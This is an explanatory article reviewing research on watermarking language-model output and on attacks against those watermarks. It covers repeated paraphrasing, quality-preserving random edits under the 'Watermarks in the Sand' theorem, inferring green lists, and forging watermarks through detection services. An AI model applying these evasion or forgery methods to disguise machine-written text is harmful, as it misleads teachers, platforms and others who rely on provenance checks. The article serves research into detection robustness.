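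Kirchenbauer and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated an ideal paraphraser. In their tests, even paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 left a detectable watermark in text from the weaker LLaMA-7B. They also think the bound doesn't explain why detection without a watermark is hard. Human and machine text probably differ a great deal already, but nobody has a simple description of the difference. A watermark adds a difference that the provider can describe exactly. Most prompts have many good answers, so there is usually room for a watermark. For example, mathematicians word their proofs of the same theorem differently even when the logical steps are identical.

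The two groups also disagree about randomness. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that a model with a fixed random seed gives only one answer to each prompt, which makes its output very different from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector that doesn't know the seed can't exploit this in a reasonable computing time, so their bound barely changes. This is a good reply for detectors without a key, but a watermark detector has one. The reply still applies to the paraphraser's own random choices, which the detector can't predict.

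### What more text can settle

The bound applies to a single sample. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* extends the analysis to several independent samples from the same source and proves that any difference becomes detectable with enough of them. The number of samples needed grows with 1/*d*², much as the text length needed to detect the watermark grows with 1/ε².

This can still be a lot of text. Suppose *d* = 0.1 for a single passage and the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for human and machine text. It then takes about 50 independent passages to reach an AUC of 0.9, and about 200 to catch 90% of machine writers at a false positive rate of 1%.

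Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in the same document are not independent and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. The first objection is only partly a problem, since the same paper also proves a version of its result for dependent sentences, though that version requires more sentences. The second is harder to avoid, but it doesn't apply to the paper's own example of a social media account with many posts.

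More text therefore settles the dispute only where some excess of green tokens survives, and that depends on the paraphraser.

Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased texts repeatedly, whereas the 2024 study tested a single round. They used 300-token watermarked news articles from OPT-13B, an open model, and set the false positive rate to 1%. The detector caught 99.8% of the originals. After one round of paraphrasing, it caught 80.7% of Dipper's versions and 54.6% of those by a small chat model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. It caught fewer than half after two rounds and fewer than 20% after five.

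We can use this to estimate how much text is needed for detection. If the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate below 20% means an average score below 1.5. By the length formula, the average text would need at least 2,200 tokens to reach z = 4 after five rounds, assuming the excess stays the same in longer texts. The result is compatible with the claim that length helps, but the text would have to be much longer. Sadasivan and colleagues leave long texts to future work.

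Repeated paraphrasing also damaged the content. Human raters gave 70% of Dipper's versions at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the content, but only 61% of the versions from the fifth round. In one example, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat rewrote a report about Ireland's under-19 women's football team. By the third round, the team had become Northern Irish, and its wins over Bulgaria and Greece had become wins over Spain and Scotland. Such errors would matter in a news story, but perhaps not to someone producing spam.

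### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a more general argument. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as edits to a few words. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even if the attacker doesn't know the key or which scheme the provider uses:

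- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt as the original.
- **Moving between good answers.** The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and a long enough series of them leads to what is practically a random good answer, whatever the starting point.

A useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so watermarked texts can make up only a small share of all good answers. If the series of changes ends at a random good answer, that answer is probably unmarked.

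The theorem requires the attacker to preserve the text's quality, but not its meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker can substitute any other essay that would get the same grade. This is enough for many students who want to cheat, but not for someone who needs to keep the facts in a particular report. The theorem can therefore be true even if every faithful paraphrase retains part of the watermark.

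Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack of this kind on news text from Llama-2-7B. It lowered the average z-score of the green-list watermark from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 compared the altered texts with the watermarked originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no clear preference, and gave them an average of −0.09. This average includes only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark. If the failed attempts produced worse text, or if the attack succeeded more often on easy texts, the average overstates how well the attack preserves quality.

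If the text's length stayed the same, the fall in z from 6.2 to 1.6 means the attack removed about 74% of the excess green tokens. By the earlier estimate, a single paraphrase removed about as much in the 2024 study. A text six times as long with the same proportion of green tokens would reach z = 4 on average. The theorem implies that further changes would eventually remove the remaining excess, if both assumptions hold.

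The attacker's tools can be much weaker than the watermarked model, which matters because someone with an equally good unmarked model could use that instead. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy over time, since better models should also be better judges of quality.

### Testing the assumptions

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested whether the assumptions hold in practice. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write 270 texts with three kinds of watermark, including the green list. They then applied seven kinds of edits, from single-word changes to rewrites of the whole document.

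They first checked whether a long series of edits makes the starting point irrelevant. For each prompt, they took two different answers, edited one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the edits had removed every trace of the origin, the model would have been right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests.

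The paper's abstract gives 100% because the researchers passed the failed tests to two stronger models, which solved them all. Retrying only the failures can't lower the score, so 98.8% is the fairer number. It is still far from 50%, which suggests that these edits did not come close to producing a random good answer.

But a text can be traceable to its origin after it has lost the watermark. An edited story may keep its plot and characters even when nearly all of its word sequences have changed. A reader would still recognise it easily, but a detector that counts green tokens would find no watermark. So although the tracing test is evidence against one of the theorem's assumptions, it doesn't show how often a watermark survives.

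The second assumption did not hold up well either. Human annotators compared 795 edited texts with their originals, and Harel-Canada and colleagues checked how well automatic judges agreed with the annotators. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds.) The judge the researchers chose for the attacks reached only 70%. According to the annotators, about a third of the edits it approved had made the text worse.

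The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average, even though Harel-Canada and colleagues allowed many more edits than an ordinary user would make. The success rate fell to 10.5% when people checked whether the resulting texts were still as good as the originals.

These averages probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because they cover all three watermarks and all seven kinds of edits, and an attacker would use the kind that works best. A better judge could also reject more of the edits that harm the text. The theorem is not in question. The models in these experiments are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so if Zhang and colleagues are right about the trend, the same tests would give higher removal rates today.

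### If the key leaks

The attackers in these experiments do not have the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues concede that the watermark fails if the key leaks, because someone with the key and a strong paraphrasing model can rewrite the text so that its share of green tokens is exactly what chance would produce. To protect the key, they recommend using several keys at once or a wide context, although a wide context usually makes the watermark less robust.

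Secrecy can also fail without a leak, as researchers have inferred the lists of some related watermarks from the models' output.

Knowledge of the green lists also makes forgery possible. Luan and colleagues tested what happens when a detection service reveals whether individual tokens are green. Without the key, they produced 1,000 texts outside the watermarked system for each version of the watermark. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector flagged all of the LeftHash texts and 902 of the SelfHash texts. The nominal rate doesn't limit forgeries like these because it applies only when the writer has no information about the lists.

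### The 2026 re-test

Luan and colleagues also repeated the GPT-3.5 paraphrasing test. They used the same γ, δ and temperature as the 2024 study and the same prompt, which asks for a rewrite by an expert copy-editor. The results were clearly worse for the watermark:

| | Kirchenbauer and colleagues | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked model | LLaMA-7B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Source of prompts | News articles | Questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" |
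| Effect of GPT-3.5 on length | Cut 600 tokens to about 300 | Lengthened texts by about 10% |
| AUC after GPT-3.5 | Above 0.85 at 200 tokens, above 0.9 at 600 | Below 0.8 |

The AUC stayed below 0.8 for both LeftHash and SelfHash. If all z-scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average score was below 1.2. In a text of 500 tokens, the relative excess ε would then be below 0.1, compared with an estimated 0.19 to 0.30 for the 2024 paraphrases. The average paraphrase would need more than 5,600 tokens, or at least 3,500 words, to reach z = 4.

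A weak watermark in the original texts is unlikely to explain the result. Luan and colleagues also tested unaltered 300-token answers from the same model to questions from the same forum, and the detectors detected more than 99% of them at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. A detection rate that high requires a relative excess of about 0.66 or more. By that estimate, GPT-3.5 removed at least 85% of the excess.

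Luan and colleagues list three differences that might explain the gap, without choosing among them: the watermarked model, the questions, and changes that OpenAI may have made to GPT-3.5 between the two studies. Text lost to summarizing can't be the reason, because their paraphrases were slightly longer than the originals.

The style of the answers may have contributed. Luan and colleagues told the model to use very simple language, short sentences and analogies that a child can understand. An expert copy-editor would probably change such a text more than they would change a news article, leaving fewer of the original word sequences. Repeating the experiment with news articles could test this guess.

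They also ran the same prompt with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer OpenAI model. Its paraphrases were about as close in meaning to the originals as GPT-3.5's. For every watermark they plotted, the scores of the paraphrased texts overlapped substantially with those of unmarked text. None of the watermarks in the study remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing by either model.

The study gives more precise detection rates for VOW, the researchers' own version of the green-list watermark. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts at every context width tested. A width of 1 preserved the most signal and a width of 4 preserved almost none under GPT-5.6 Luna, as we would expect, because each edit redraws more colours when the width is larger.

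Lighter editing weakened detection much less. When Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with likely synonyms, the LeftHash and SelfHash detectors still caught more than 85% of the texts at the 1% level, given enough tokens.

The re-test used texts of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. It contradicts the 2024 AUC figures as a general description of detection at these lengths, but it doesn't show whether a detector would succeed on a paraphrase of 5,000 or 10,000 tokens. According to the length formula, it would if the small excess persists. An AUC below 0.8 is compatible with such an excess, but it could also come from a few lightly paraphrased texts among many that have lost the watermark completely. In that case, longer texts would not make most paraphrases detectable.

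Luan and colleagues conclude that watermark detection is best suited to relatively intact text, and that a negative result after substantial rewriting is weak evidence of where the text came from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues are more optimistic about paraphrasing, but they write that sufficiently motivated attackers can break watermarks. They think the case for watermarking is strongest when nobody is trying to hide a text's origin, for example when a developer wants to keep machine-written text out of future models' training data.
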